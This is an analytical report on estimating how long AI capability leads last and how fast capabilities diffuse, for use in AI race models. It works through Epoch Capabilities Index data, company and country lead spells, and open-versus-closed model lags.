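# Estimating how long AI leads last and how fast capabilities spread

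## What a race model needs to know about leads and imitation

A race model is a formal or simulated account of developers (companies or countries) competing to reach an AI capability first. These models grew out of economists' work on patent races in the late 1970s and 1980s, as the short literature survey in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) recounts. The AI versions add the risk that a developer in a hurry will cause a disaster that harms everyone, itself included.

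A race model needs values for lead persistence and the diffusion rate. Lead persistence is how long it takes a rival to match the leader. The diffusion rate is how fast the leader's capability raises the follower's, for instance through published research or through training on the outputs of the leader's models. Analysts infer both values from the test scores and release dates of AI models because neither is observed directly, and the inference can go wrong in several places.

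### Why the size of the lead matters

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. In the model, each team has a capability, meaning the speed at which it could develop transformative AI if it took no precautions. Each team then picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Taking more precautions slows a team down, and the fastest team wins, so every team has a reason to cut its precautions slightly. The winner's best choice of safety depends on Δ, the capability difference between the top team and the runner-up. The larger Δ is, the more precautions the top team can take and still finish first.

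*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) converts a lead into a probability of winning. Two players each choose between racing and a moratorium. If both pause, the front-runner wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its relative advantage and σ is technological uncertainty. That probability is 50 percent with no lead, 73 percent with a lead of σ, and 88 percent with a lead of 2σ. A player that races while the other pauses gets a boost of (1 − s)/σ, where s is the racer's safety level, 0.85 in the paper. If σ is 0.1, for illustration, a front-runner that pauses alone wins 38 percent of the time with a lead of 0.1 and 62 percent of the time with a lead of 0.2. A fairly small change in Δ can therefore determine whether a front-runner that pauses alone is still likely to win, so anyone applying the model would first have to decide how many benchmark points, or how many months, equal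 0.1.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses calendar time. In its baseline scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it needs only 4.4 months. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for real countries, but they show that knowing a follower is six months behind is not enough to determine how long a leader could safely stop.

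The lead may also change how the players behave. Early AI race games, such as the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), gave players strategies of always following or always ignoring safety precautions, and added conditional strategies to see whether those could promote safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired human participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This result comes from an exploratory analysis of a very simple game, and two people in an experiment differ greatly from two laboratories. If the result applies to laboratories even partly, a modeller who misjudges the lead will also misjudge how cautious the follower will be.

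### One gap, several lags

A hypothetical graph plots capability scores against time, with one line for the frontier and one for a follower. The frontier is the best score any model has reached at each date. It is at 150 today and rises 15 points a year. The follower is at 140 and rises 10 points a year.

The score gap today is 10 points, the vertical distance between the lines. The backward-looking lag is the horizontal distance from the follower's present position left to the upper line. It is eight months, because the leader stood at 140 eight months ago. The forward-looking lag is the distance from the leader's present position right to the lower line, which is twelve months if the follower holds its pace. A journalist could correctly write on the same day that the follower is ten points, eight months or a year behind. If the follower sped up tomorrow to 20 points a year, its forward-looking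 lag would fall to six months, but the backward-looking lag, which is measured against the leader's past scores, would still be eight.

Most published estimates give the backward-looking lag, because the data for it already exist. A race model usually needs the forward-looking lag, which measures how much time the leader has left. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calls estimating this lag a forecasting exercise, because it depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much new AI speeds up its own developers.

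Developers release a model every few weeks or months, so their progress comes in steps rather than a smooth line, and a follower's new model usually falls between two of the leader's in capability. An analyst can measure the lag from the release of the leader's next weaker model, which overstates it, or from the next stronger one, which understates it. The analyst can instead fit a curve to each side's releases and compare the curves. scaling01 prefers the curves but grants that they depend on the choice of regression model and hide breaks in a trend.

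### Where a single score comes from

All of this presupposes one score per model, and raw test results do not supply it. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, few of them cover every model, and percentages bunch up near the top of the scale. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method for scoring exams, deals with these problems by estimating the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. In its simplest, one-parameter form, the chance of success is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

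P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent. The chance rises to 73 percent if ability is one unit higher and 88 percent if it is two units higher, and falls to 27 percent if it is one unit lower. The front-runner's odds above follow the same curve. Abilities and difficulties are both unknown beforehand, so a computer finds the values that together best fit all the right and wrong answers. Two models can therefore share a scale even if they took partly different tests, as long as enough other results connect them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used score for AI models, applies this method to whole benchmarks and gives each one a slope as well as a difficulty.

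Under this method, the same gap in scores can represent different gaps in ability. On a test of equally hard questions, raising a score from 50 to 55 percent takes 0.2 units of ability, while raising it from 90 to 95 percent takes about 0.75, almost four times as much. A follower may therefore seem to be closing in on a leader only because the leader's score is near the maximum.

The scale has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score that is 10 percent higher does not mean a model is 10 percent more capable. The backward-looking lag depends only on the date when the leader passed the follower's level, so it stays the same under any change of scale that keeps the models in the same order. A forward-looking lag can change with the scale if the analyst gets it by extending a straight line, because a line that is straight on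 one scale may bend on another.

Any single scale of capability is a simplification, however good it is. A follower can match the leader at coding but trail it badly in mathematics, so it has two different lags, and the index blends them.

### Gaps that have not closed yet

Suppose an analyst marks three levels on the scale and notes when each developer crossed them. The leader crossed the lowest level in January 2025 and the follower in June, a gap of five months. The leader crossed the middle level in April and the follower in October, a gap of six months. The leader crossed the highest level in June 2025, and the follower has not crossed it as of June 2026.

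The finished gaps average 5.5 months. But the open gap has already lasted twelve months, and including it would raise the average to 7.7 even if the follower closed it tomorrow. The final length of an open gap is unknown, a problem statisticians call censoring. Leaving open gaps out biases the average downward, because short gaps enter the sample while long ones are still running. The bias is worst for the most recent levels, which are the ones a forecaster cares about.

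The usual remedy is to keep the open gap in the data as "at least twelve months", much as medical researchers count patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Backward-looking lags avoid the problem by taking the follower's score at any date and measuring how much earlier the leader first had that score. The leader's date is always on record, but the lag gives no information about the level that the follower has so far failed to reach.

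### Diffusion as a slope and as a jump

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) offers a starting point for modeling the diffusion rate. Nelson and Phelps wanted to explain why better-educated farmers and managers adopt new techniques sooner. In their simpler model, the technology in use lags the best available technology by a fixed number of years, and more education makes that lag shorter. They found this unsatisfactory, partly because the lag did not depend on how profitable the unused techniques were. In their second model, the technology in use improves at a rate proportional to the gap between it and the best available technology.

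The 1966 version has no term for progress that the follower makes by itself. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, who compared the productivity of countries, write growth as the sum of a country's own innovation and a catch-up term. They work with percentage growth and ratios of productivity. For a capability index measured in points, a plain difference is the natural counterpart:

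dF/dt = a + δ(L − F)

F is the follower's score and L is the leader's. The left-hand side is the follower's speed in points per year, a is how fast it would improve on its own, and δ is the diffusion rate, the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes per year. In the two-line example, the gap was 10 points. If a is 5 points a year and δ is 0.5, diffusion adds another 5 points a year, so the follower climbs at 10 points a year, as in the graph.

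Gan uses an equation of this form, except that the follower's own research speeds up as its computing power and capability grow. In that paper's baseline, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap per month, so δ is about 1.3 per year. The yearly rate can exceed 1 because it applies to the remaining gap, which shrinks as diffusion closes it. If the leader made no progress, diffusion alone would close a little over 70 percent of the original gap in a year.

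In the equation, the diffusion term is zero when the follower draws level, so only the follower's own growth, a, can carry it past the leader. Diffusion also weakens as the gap narrows. A follower therefore takes longer to reach today's frontier if the leader stops there than if the leader keeps advancing, because the leader's progress keeps the gap and the diffusion larger. Past lags come from periods when leaders kept advancing, so, other things equal, they will tend to understate how long a leader could pause before the follower catches up.

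Proportional catch-up is an assumption. Benhabib and Spiegel also consider a logistic variant in which diffusion weakens when the follower is very far behind, as it might if distant technology is hard to adopt. Every follower ends up growing at the leader's pace under the proportional form, but a follower with too little education falls ever further behind under the logistic one. Their data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favoured the logistic form. By its estimates, 27 countries had too little education to gain on the United States, and 22 of them did lose ground, though Benhabib and Spiegel do not treat this count as a formal test. Countries are a loose analogy for AI developers, but it seems fair to infer that a δ estimated from close rivals may not hold for distant ones.

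Another tradition in growth economics treats catching up as a sudden jump rather than a gradual process. Akcigit and Ates, in *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism*, model industries in which two firms compete and one may lead by a single step. In each unit of time there is a fixed chance, which they too call δ, that knowledge reaches the follower and immediately brings it level with the leader, as when a patent expires. The follower can also catch up through its own innovation.

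Suppose δ is 0.5 a year in both forms, the leader makes no progress, and the follower does no research. In the gradual form, diffusion closes 39 percent of the gap within a year. In the jump form, there is a 39 percent chance that the whole gap closes within the year and a 61 percent chance that it stays the same. The average gap is the same in both, so data on average gaps could not distinguish them. The difference matters a great deal to a leader deciding how cautious to be, because the gradual form leaves it a smaller but dependable lead, while under the jump form it could keep its whole lead or lose it all. Diffusion in AI plausibly takes both forms, with know-how spreading steadily and an occasional published method or leaked design letting followers gain a whole step at once.

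Diffusion also affects the leader's incentives. In Akcigit and Ates's model, faster diffusion makes firms innovate less, especially when they are neck and neck, because a lead is worth less if a rival will soon copy it. A race model that changes δ but holds the leader's effort fixed omits this effect.

### What anyone can observe

The scores and release dates of public models are on record, with some measurement error in the scores. From these an analyst can compute the score gap, the backward-looking lag and how fast each side has been climbing. The follower's own growth, a, and δ can't be read off separately, because the scores show only their combined effect. In the example, a speed of 10 points a year fits a = 5 with δ = 0.5, a = 10 with no diffusion, and a = 1 with δ = 0.9 equally well. These combinations give the same speed today but different catch-up times if the leader halts. A follower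 that relies on its own research covers the 10 points in a year, while one that depends on diffusion slows sharply as the gap narrows.

A long record could separate diffusion from the follower's own growth, since diffusion should make the follower speed up when the gap widens and slow down when it narrows. But there are few releases to work with, and the follower's own growth also changes over the same months for reasons such as a new computing cluster or a larger staff.

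Unreleased models also distort estimates of the lag. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but scaling01 notes from the model's system card that employees had access from 24 February, six weeks earlier. If the follower releases its models as soon as they work and the leader waits six weeks, a lag measured from public releases will be six weeks too short. If both wait equally long, the error cancels. scaling01 suspects that the leading American companies were holding back stronger models in mid-2026, but this is only an informed guess. Hidden capabilities also matter for strategy. In a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, they make it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace.

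Modellers tend to work backwards from judgments. Gan chose δ so that the model would reproduce two figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: a lead of roughly six months, within a proposed range of four to eight, and about twelve months for the follower to catch a leader that halts. The result is sensitive to the assumed lead. In a simplified version with constant own growth, and with the twelve months held fixed, diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, 80 percent if it is six, and 58 percent if it is eight.

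## Who holds the top score: model, company or country

The fullest public record of who has led in AI comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. Sorting the scores by release date shows which models set records and how long each lead lasted. A model typically holds the top score for about seven weeks and a company for about twelve, while the United States has held it for more than three years without a break.

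### How the index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the same logistic curve as in the one-parameter formula. The slope depends on how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 percent if the slope is 1 and 95 percent if it is 3. A steep benchmark therefore separates models sharply, but only over a narrow range of capability.

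Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Fitting the formula to these scores doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets both for its index by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. In the 2025 fit, these two models were 0.84 units apart, so one index point is about 0.04 units. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a one-point lead is the difference between scoring 50 and 51 percent.

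According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about one point every 26 days. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without reasoning advanced by only 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and found a pace of about 15 points a year after that.

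When two companies are close, which one comes first can depend on differences in skill that a single number hides. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. How much each benchmark counts toward the overall score is also partly arbitrary. For example, a benchmark split into two similar halves would count twice.

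### The lead by model

OpenAI's GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, held the top score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Epoch AI counted 17 further leaders through June 2026, in an analysis featured in *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 lasted longest, at 98 days.

Epoch AI's newer table, which uses data as of 1 September 2026, gives nearly the same result. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the top score on 9 June and still held it on 1 September, 84 days later. The sixteen finished leads between GPT-4's and Fable 5's have a median of 48 days. Including Fable 5's lead as "at least 84 days" raises the median to 49. Because that lead is already longer than the median, the median will stay at 49 however long the lead lasts, whereas an average would keep rising.

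The top score may have changed since September. Globaïa, which runs a dashboard on Epoch's data, lists a top score of 174 and counts 12 times that the lead passed from one lab to another. But the dashboard is undated and gives GPT-4 a score of 122 rather than 126, so its numbers cannot simply be added to Epoch's table.

Release dates also add some error. Epoch's September table dates Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model that displaced o1, to 31 March 2025, which would give o1 104 days in the lead. The July count of 98 days implies a release date of 25 March, and the table with models up to December 2025 lists 9 April, which would make the lead 113 days.

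*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's news report on the July analysis, presents models' short stays at the top as evidence of much fiercer competition. That is partly right, but in eight of the 17 changes at the top since GPT-4, one OpenAI model replaced another. A model's time at the top also depends on how often its own developer releases something better, so a short stay doesn't always mean that the developer lost its lead.

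The time until a rival company matches a model's score is a closer measure of how long a lead lasts. OpenAI's o3 held the top score for only 55 days before OpenAI's own o3-pro replaced it. But in the September table, no rival reached o3's 147.06 points until Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 216 days after o3's release. This figure is also sensitive to small changes in scores. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, was 0.15 points behind o3 in that table but 0.66 points ahead in the earlier table from Epoch AI, which would cut the 216 days to 84.

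### The lead by company

Joining consecutive models from the same company gives the following spells, all from the September table.

| Company | Leading models | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 29 Feb 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 9 Apr 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 9 Apr 2024 | 20 Jun 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 12 Sep 2024 | 84 |
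| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 Sep 2024 | 31 Mar 2025 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 16 Apr 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 9 Jun 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | open on 1 Sep 2026 | at least 84 |

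OpenAI's first spell in the lead probably began before the table starts. The edition with models up to December 2025 also scores some from 2022, and in it OpenAI's GPT-3.5 leads from March 2022. That would make the spell almost two years long. Epoch AI warns that data on such early models are sparse and the scores noisy.

After GPT-4, the median company spell in the lead is 84 days, counting the one still running, but this median describes no particular company well. OpenAI's last three spells lasted between six and just over seven months, while no finished spell by Anthropic or Google exceeded 84 days. Between GPT-4's release and 1 September 2026, OpenAI led about 80 percent of the time. It lost the lead four times before Fable 5 and regained it after 40, 84, 16 and 23 days. A race model would miss this pattern if it gave every company the same chance of losing the lead, or if it assumed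 that a company that falls behind stays behind.

Such quick recoveries are plausible if the companies are close in capability. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among others, were within about 0.2 units of each other. At their estimated rate of 0.55 units a year, that gap is a little over four months of progress.

### Leads smaller than the error

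Fable 5 took the top score from GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.77 points, or about 20 days of progress at the current pace. The 90 percent confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is equivalent to five and a half months of progress, and the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is almost the same.

Epoch also fits all the scores jointly, so new benchmarks can change a model's score even when its own results have not changed. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported Epoch's scores as 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In the July analysis GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.29 to 161.00. By September Fable 5 was ahead again. If the July scores are used, Anthropic's latest spell in the lead never happened, and OpenAI's spell that began in December 2025 is still going.

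In 15 of the 17 changes of leader since GPT-4, the intervals of the old and new leaders overlap. The exceptions are when o1-mini passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and when o1 passed o1-mini. This count treats the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 as exact, because those two models define the scale and so have no intervals. Overlap does not prove a tie, because the scores of two models that took many of the same tests share some of the same errors, so the difference between the scores can be more certain than either score.

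Epoch AI ranks models by their central estimates and counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader. It expects that counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several leads moderately. Under a stricter rule, a new model takes the lead only if the bottom of its interval is above the top of the existing leader's. This leaves six of the 17 changes and raises the median time at the top after GPT-4 from 49 days to 110, counting the latest leader's time so far.

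The company spells change even more. Under the strict rule, OpenAI leads for 32 months, from March 2023 to November 2025. Google then leads until March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro puts OpenAI back in front, and Anthropic never leads. This rule favours the incumbent, which keeps the lead in every doubtful case. It also produces close calls, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet falling 0.06 points short of the top of GPT-4's interval. Still, a modeller could use this index to defend an estimate that a company's lead lasts either three months or over two years, depending mostly on how they treat near-ties.

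The index also tracks the public frontier. Epoch's July table lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without a score, so if that model put Anthropic ahead in the spring of 2026, the lead would not appear in the table of spells.

### The lead by country

Near-ties between American companies do not affect the length of the American lead. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and one edition of Epoch's data lists its models under both the United States and the United Kingdom.) Measured from GPT-4's release, the American lead had lasted 1,267 days, or almost three and a half years, by 1 September 2026 and had not ended.

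A country's score is the best score of any of its companies, so a country can keep the lead when one of its companies loses it. The lead has changed companies nine times since GPT-4, each time from one American company to another. To take the lead from the United States, a Chinese developer would have to outscore OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time.

The leading country has not yet lost the top score in these data, so nobody can calculate an average length for a country's lead, but the 3.47 years it has led so far set a loose lower limit. Suppose the leading country loses the top at a constant rate of λ times per year. The chance that it keeps the lead for 3.47 years is then e^(−3.47λ), which falls to 5 percent when λ is 0.86, or an average lead of 14 months. Averages much shorter than that are therefore implausible, but the data are consistent with an average of either two years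 or twenty. The constant rate is a strong assumption, since new chip supplies or a new training method could change it quickly.

The length of a country's lead also differs from its margin. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, by Epoch's estimate, so the United States has led for years with a margin of only months. A modeller who took the 1,267 days as the time America could pause without losing its lead would be badly wrong. The margin is the right input for Gan's model, while a model in which players take turns in the lead requires the length of each turn.

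The choice of player should depend on the decision that the model of the race is meant to explain. If the question is whether a company will cut back on safety testing to stay first, the time each company holds the top score matters, and OpenAI may need a different value from its rivals. If the question is whether the United States could slow all its developers at once, changes of leader among them can be ignored, and the gap with China matters. The time a single AI model spends on top mostly helps measure how often the frontier moves, because AI models don't make decisions about the race.

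A lead can also be measured between closed and open-weight models. Every leader in Epoch AI's table since GPT-4 has been closed, but Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been only four months behind on average since January 2026.

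## Open and closed models: why estimates run from three months to ten

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and the developer cannot recall them. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore shows how long a capability is available only through a company's own service before it becomes freely available. Recent estimates of this lag range from about three to ten months, although several draw on the same collection of test results. The estimates differ mostly because analysts use different criteria for when an open model has caught up, and different tests.

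### Epoch's three estimates

Epoch AI's oldest and longest estimate, reported by TIME in 2024, put open models about a year behind the best closed ones. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model Meta released in July 2024, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release. Epoch AI later gave its one-year estimate as a range of 5 to 22 months.

In October 2025 Epoch AI used its capabilities index to estimate that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI rounded this down to three months in its headline. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the estimate for 1 January to 28 May of that year and found a lag of four months and a score gap of 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points.

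The estimates from 2024 and 2025 cover many of the same months, yet one is over three times the other. Llama 3.1 405B shows how this can happen. It matched GPT-4 16 months after GPT-4's release, but by then newer models had passed GPT-4, and Llama had nearly caught them too. In Epoch AI's October table, Llama scored 128.1, GPT-4 scored 126, GPT-4o (ten weeks older than Llama) scored 128.4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (one month older) scored 130. Epoch AI treated Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as level, so there was no gap until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The forward-looking lag, counted from GPT-4's release, was the 16 months during which only closed models had GPT-4's capability. The backward-looking lag, counted from Llama's release in July 2024, was zero because Llama was level with the frontier that day.

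The October average also includes open models' long lag in reaching GPT-4's level. Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese open-weight model from May 2024, as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 against 126. But Epoch AI averaged the lag over score levels, so shorter lags at higher levels could offset this one. The average also covers 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1-preview after about four months.

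Censoring lowered the October figure further, because Epoch AI could measure a lag only at levels that open models had reached. The best open-weight score in its table was 139.6, for the May 2025 version of R1, while GPT-5 scored 150. Apart from near-ties, the average left out the levels between those scores, even though OpenAI's o3, at 144.2, had been out for six months. However, Epoch AI had too few results to score some newer open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so the score gap in October probably looked larger than it was.

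The rise from 3.5 to four months is weak evidence that open models fell further behind, because the May calculation averages over days rather than score levels and does not drop the levels still out of reach. Four months is also well within October's interval. The 7 points and the 8 points are not directly comparable either, because refitting the index changes the scores. For example, o3 was 5.8 points below GPT-5 in the October table but 2.7 below it in the May table.

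### Eight points and four months

Epoch AI's two figures for 2026, a gap of 8 points and a gap of four months, seem inconsistent. If the frontier rises by 14 or 15 points a year, 8 points should take 6.4 to 6.9 months, and four months should add only about 5 points.

Epoch AI's matching rule explains this. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model released by then and finds the most recent date when the frontier model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To judge significance, Epoch AI uses the bootstrap, which here means resampling its benchmark scores with replacement and refitting the index on each resample. The open model counts as having caught up if it outscores the earlier frontier model in at least 5 percent of these refits, even if it loses all the others.

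When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag grew from four months to six. The tie rule accounts for about two of the missing two and a half to three months. The rest may come from the frontier's uneven steps. Epoch AI also counts from the last day a matched model led rather than from its release, which shortens the lag a little under either rule.

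For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in the May table. GPT-5.5 Pro led on 28 May with 159.4, so Kimi was 7.8 points behind, or more than six months at the usual pace. By central estimates, Kimi had not caught Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so its lag was at least 191 days. If Kimi scored higher in at least 5 percent of the refits against each leader up to GPT-5.2 Pro, at 154.2, but not against GPT-5.3 Codex, which reached 155.9 on 5 February, its lag would be 112 days, a little under four months. Treating a 2.6-point deficit as a tie would thus shorten the lag by about two and a half months.

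The tie rule resolves every uncertain comparison in the follower's favor, so the estimated lag depends on how much data there is. If open models have taken fewer tests, their scores are less certain, more comparisons count as ties, and the lag shrinks. Epoch AI's four months is best read as the time since closed models were clearly ahead. The right input for a race model is usually the most likely lag, and the six-month figure is a better estimate of that. October's estimate has the same problem to a greater degree, since covering 7 points in 3.5 months would mean the frontier rose 24 points a year.

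### A clock for every score level

Gaps on single benchmarks are even harder to convert into time. In early 2025, Epoch AI reported that Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, trailed OpenAI's o1 by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and by 29 points on a mathematics test. To use either gap in a race model, researchers would first have to estimate how many months it represents.

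Ihle (2026) did this for 17 benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026. Nearly all the data came from Epoch AI's benchmark collection. On most benchmarks, Ihle marked a level at every 5 percent and measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model crossing it. If the same two models were the first to cross several levels of one benchmark, the gap counted once. Ihle then dated each gap by the open model's release and drew a smoothed curve through the roughly 110 data points.

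On the eight private benchmarks, open models came out roughly 8 to 10 months behind in May 2026. On the nine public ones they were roughly 4 to 6 months behind. Both curves reach their lowest point around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and rise afterwards. Restricting the open side to Chinese models barely changes the results back to July 2024, though before then the Chinese lag was notably longer. (On Epoch's index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed together, have trailed American ones by between 4 and 14 months since 2023.)

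Ihle calls these numbers backward-looking, but the threshold clock measures something slightly different from Epoch AI's rule. For example, suppose an open model raises the best open score on a test from 20 to 50 percent, and closed models reached 25 percent ten months ago and 50 percent five months ago. The open model's backward-looking lag is five months, because that is how long ago closed models reached its score. The threshold clock also records a ten-month gap, because the new model is the first open one to pass 25 percent. A reader on LessWrong asked how Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on one test when its score suggested a shorter lag. Ihle replied that the model was less than ten months behind but had closed a gap of around ten months. The threshold clock should therefore give somewhat longer lags than Epoch AI's rule, even on identical data.

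yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a rule that tends to give shorter ones. Whenever an open-weight model sets a new open record on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, the lag runs from the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. By this count the lag had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. The rule ignores the older gaps that a new open model closes along the way, and it takes no account of the weeks between open releases, when the best open model is ageing. The index also relies on tests such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which are public, so the result belongs beside Ihle's 4 to 6 months rather than the 8 to 10.

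The two analyses disagree about the trend, however. In yaroslavvb's data, the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3, and has narrowed since, while in Ihle's it was near its minimum a few weeks later and has widened since. Timing may explain some of the disagreement. R1 followed V3 by only 25 days, and one release can cut the lag by months, but a smoothed curve blurs such sudden drops.

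But the tests also rank V3 very differently. yaroslavvb's index puts it level with Claude 3 Opus, which came out in early 2024, 9.8 months before V3. The research firm SemiAnalysis (2026) counts V3 (94.1) as a match for GPT-4o (95.5), which came out 7.5 months before V3. Epoch AI's October table puts V3 ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and behind o1-mini, which came out 3.5 months before V3. With estimates of the lag for one release ranging from 3.5 to 9.8 months, it is hard to say with confidence whether the gap has been growing or shrinking since.

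### Why private tests show a longer lag

The obvious explanation is that developers train their models on the tests. Anyone can download the questions of a public benchmark, and a developer can include them in the training data by accident or tune a model until it does well on similar questions. If developers of open models do this more than developers of closed ones, open models reach each public benchmark score too early, and the measured lag is too short. Epoch AI lists this as one reason its four-month estimate may understate the true gap. It gave a similar warning in 2025 about open models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card. It estimated that these were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier but thought the lag in real use might be somewhat longer.

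Experience with the models supports this. Interconnects (2026), a newsletter on AI, describes open models as very far behind on a few unusual tests, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, and unexpectedly strong on many others. In use they are less robust, for instance with long inputs. Ihle suspects that the lag on real work exceeds even the private figure. His reasons are that developers also train on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks usually contain, and that large closed companies learn more from paying customers. Ihle presents this as speculation, and it cannot be tested with the benchmark data.

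The two groups of tests also differ in what they measure, though. The longest lags were on the three reasoning benchmarks, all of which are private. Open models may be weak at reasoning puzzles, or at anything they have not practised, and 17 benchmarks are too few to tell which. A better experiment would give the same models two versions of one test, one published and one secret.

The quality of the scores varies as well. Ihle had Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, check who had run each test. The table groups the benchmarks by the result of that check.

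| Access | One evaluator, comparable runs | Mostly, with a caveat | Self-reported, submitted or mixed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench |
| Private | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | none |

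On Humanity's Last Exam, every level that an open model crossed first depends on one of five scores that Ihle's team added by hand from public or self-reported sources. Developers have an incentive to report results from their best settings, so these scores probably understate the public lag.

Several other problems affect mainly the private lag, and most of them make it too long. One is that evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and rent open models from other providers that promise not to store data. WeirdML, METR and FrontierMath all do this. A provider's bugs can lower a model's score without anyone noticing, so the open model appears to reach each level later than it did. The private lag is about four months longer than the public one, which corresponds to nearly 5 points on Epoch's index. Nobody has measured the size of the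 hosting effect, but it probably cannot explain the whole difference. Faulty hosting would have to lower an open model's score by more than the 3.4 points Moonshot gained between Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6, and evaluators who compare providers would probably notice a loss that large.

Leaked questions have the same effect on the lag. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The organisers of ARC-AGI keep their questions offline but must send them to the companies' services to test closed models. If either exposure helped a closed model, it reached some score levels too early, which overstates the lag. Private questions may therefore be less private for some developers than for others, and on these two families of tests the advantage would go to closed models.

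Luck also makes the lag appear to start too early. The first model to cross a level has often scored a little too high by chance, and evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed side more chances at a lucky score. Suppose chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and an evaluator tests five equally good closed models and two equally good open ones. On average, the best closed score will be 2.3 points too high and the best open score 1.1 points too high. If both sides gain 2 points a month on that test, luck adds about 18 days to the lag. Ihle acknowledges the problem but did not correct for it.

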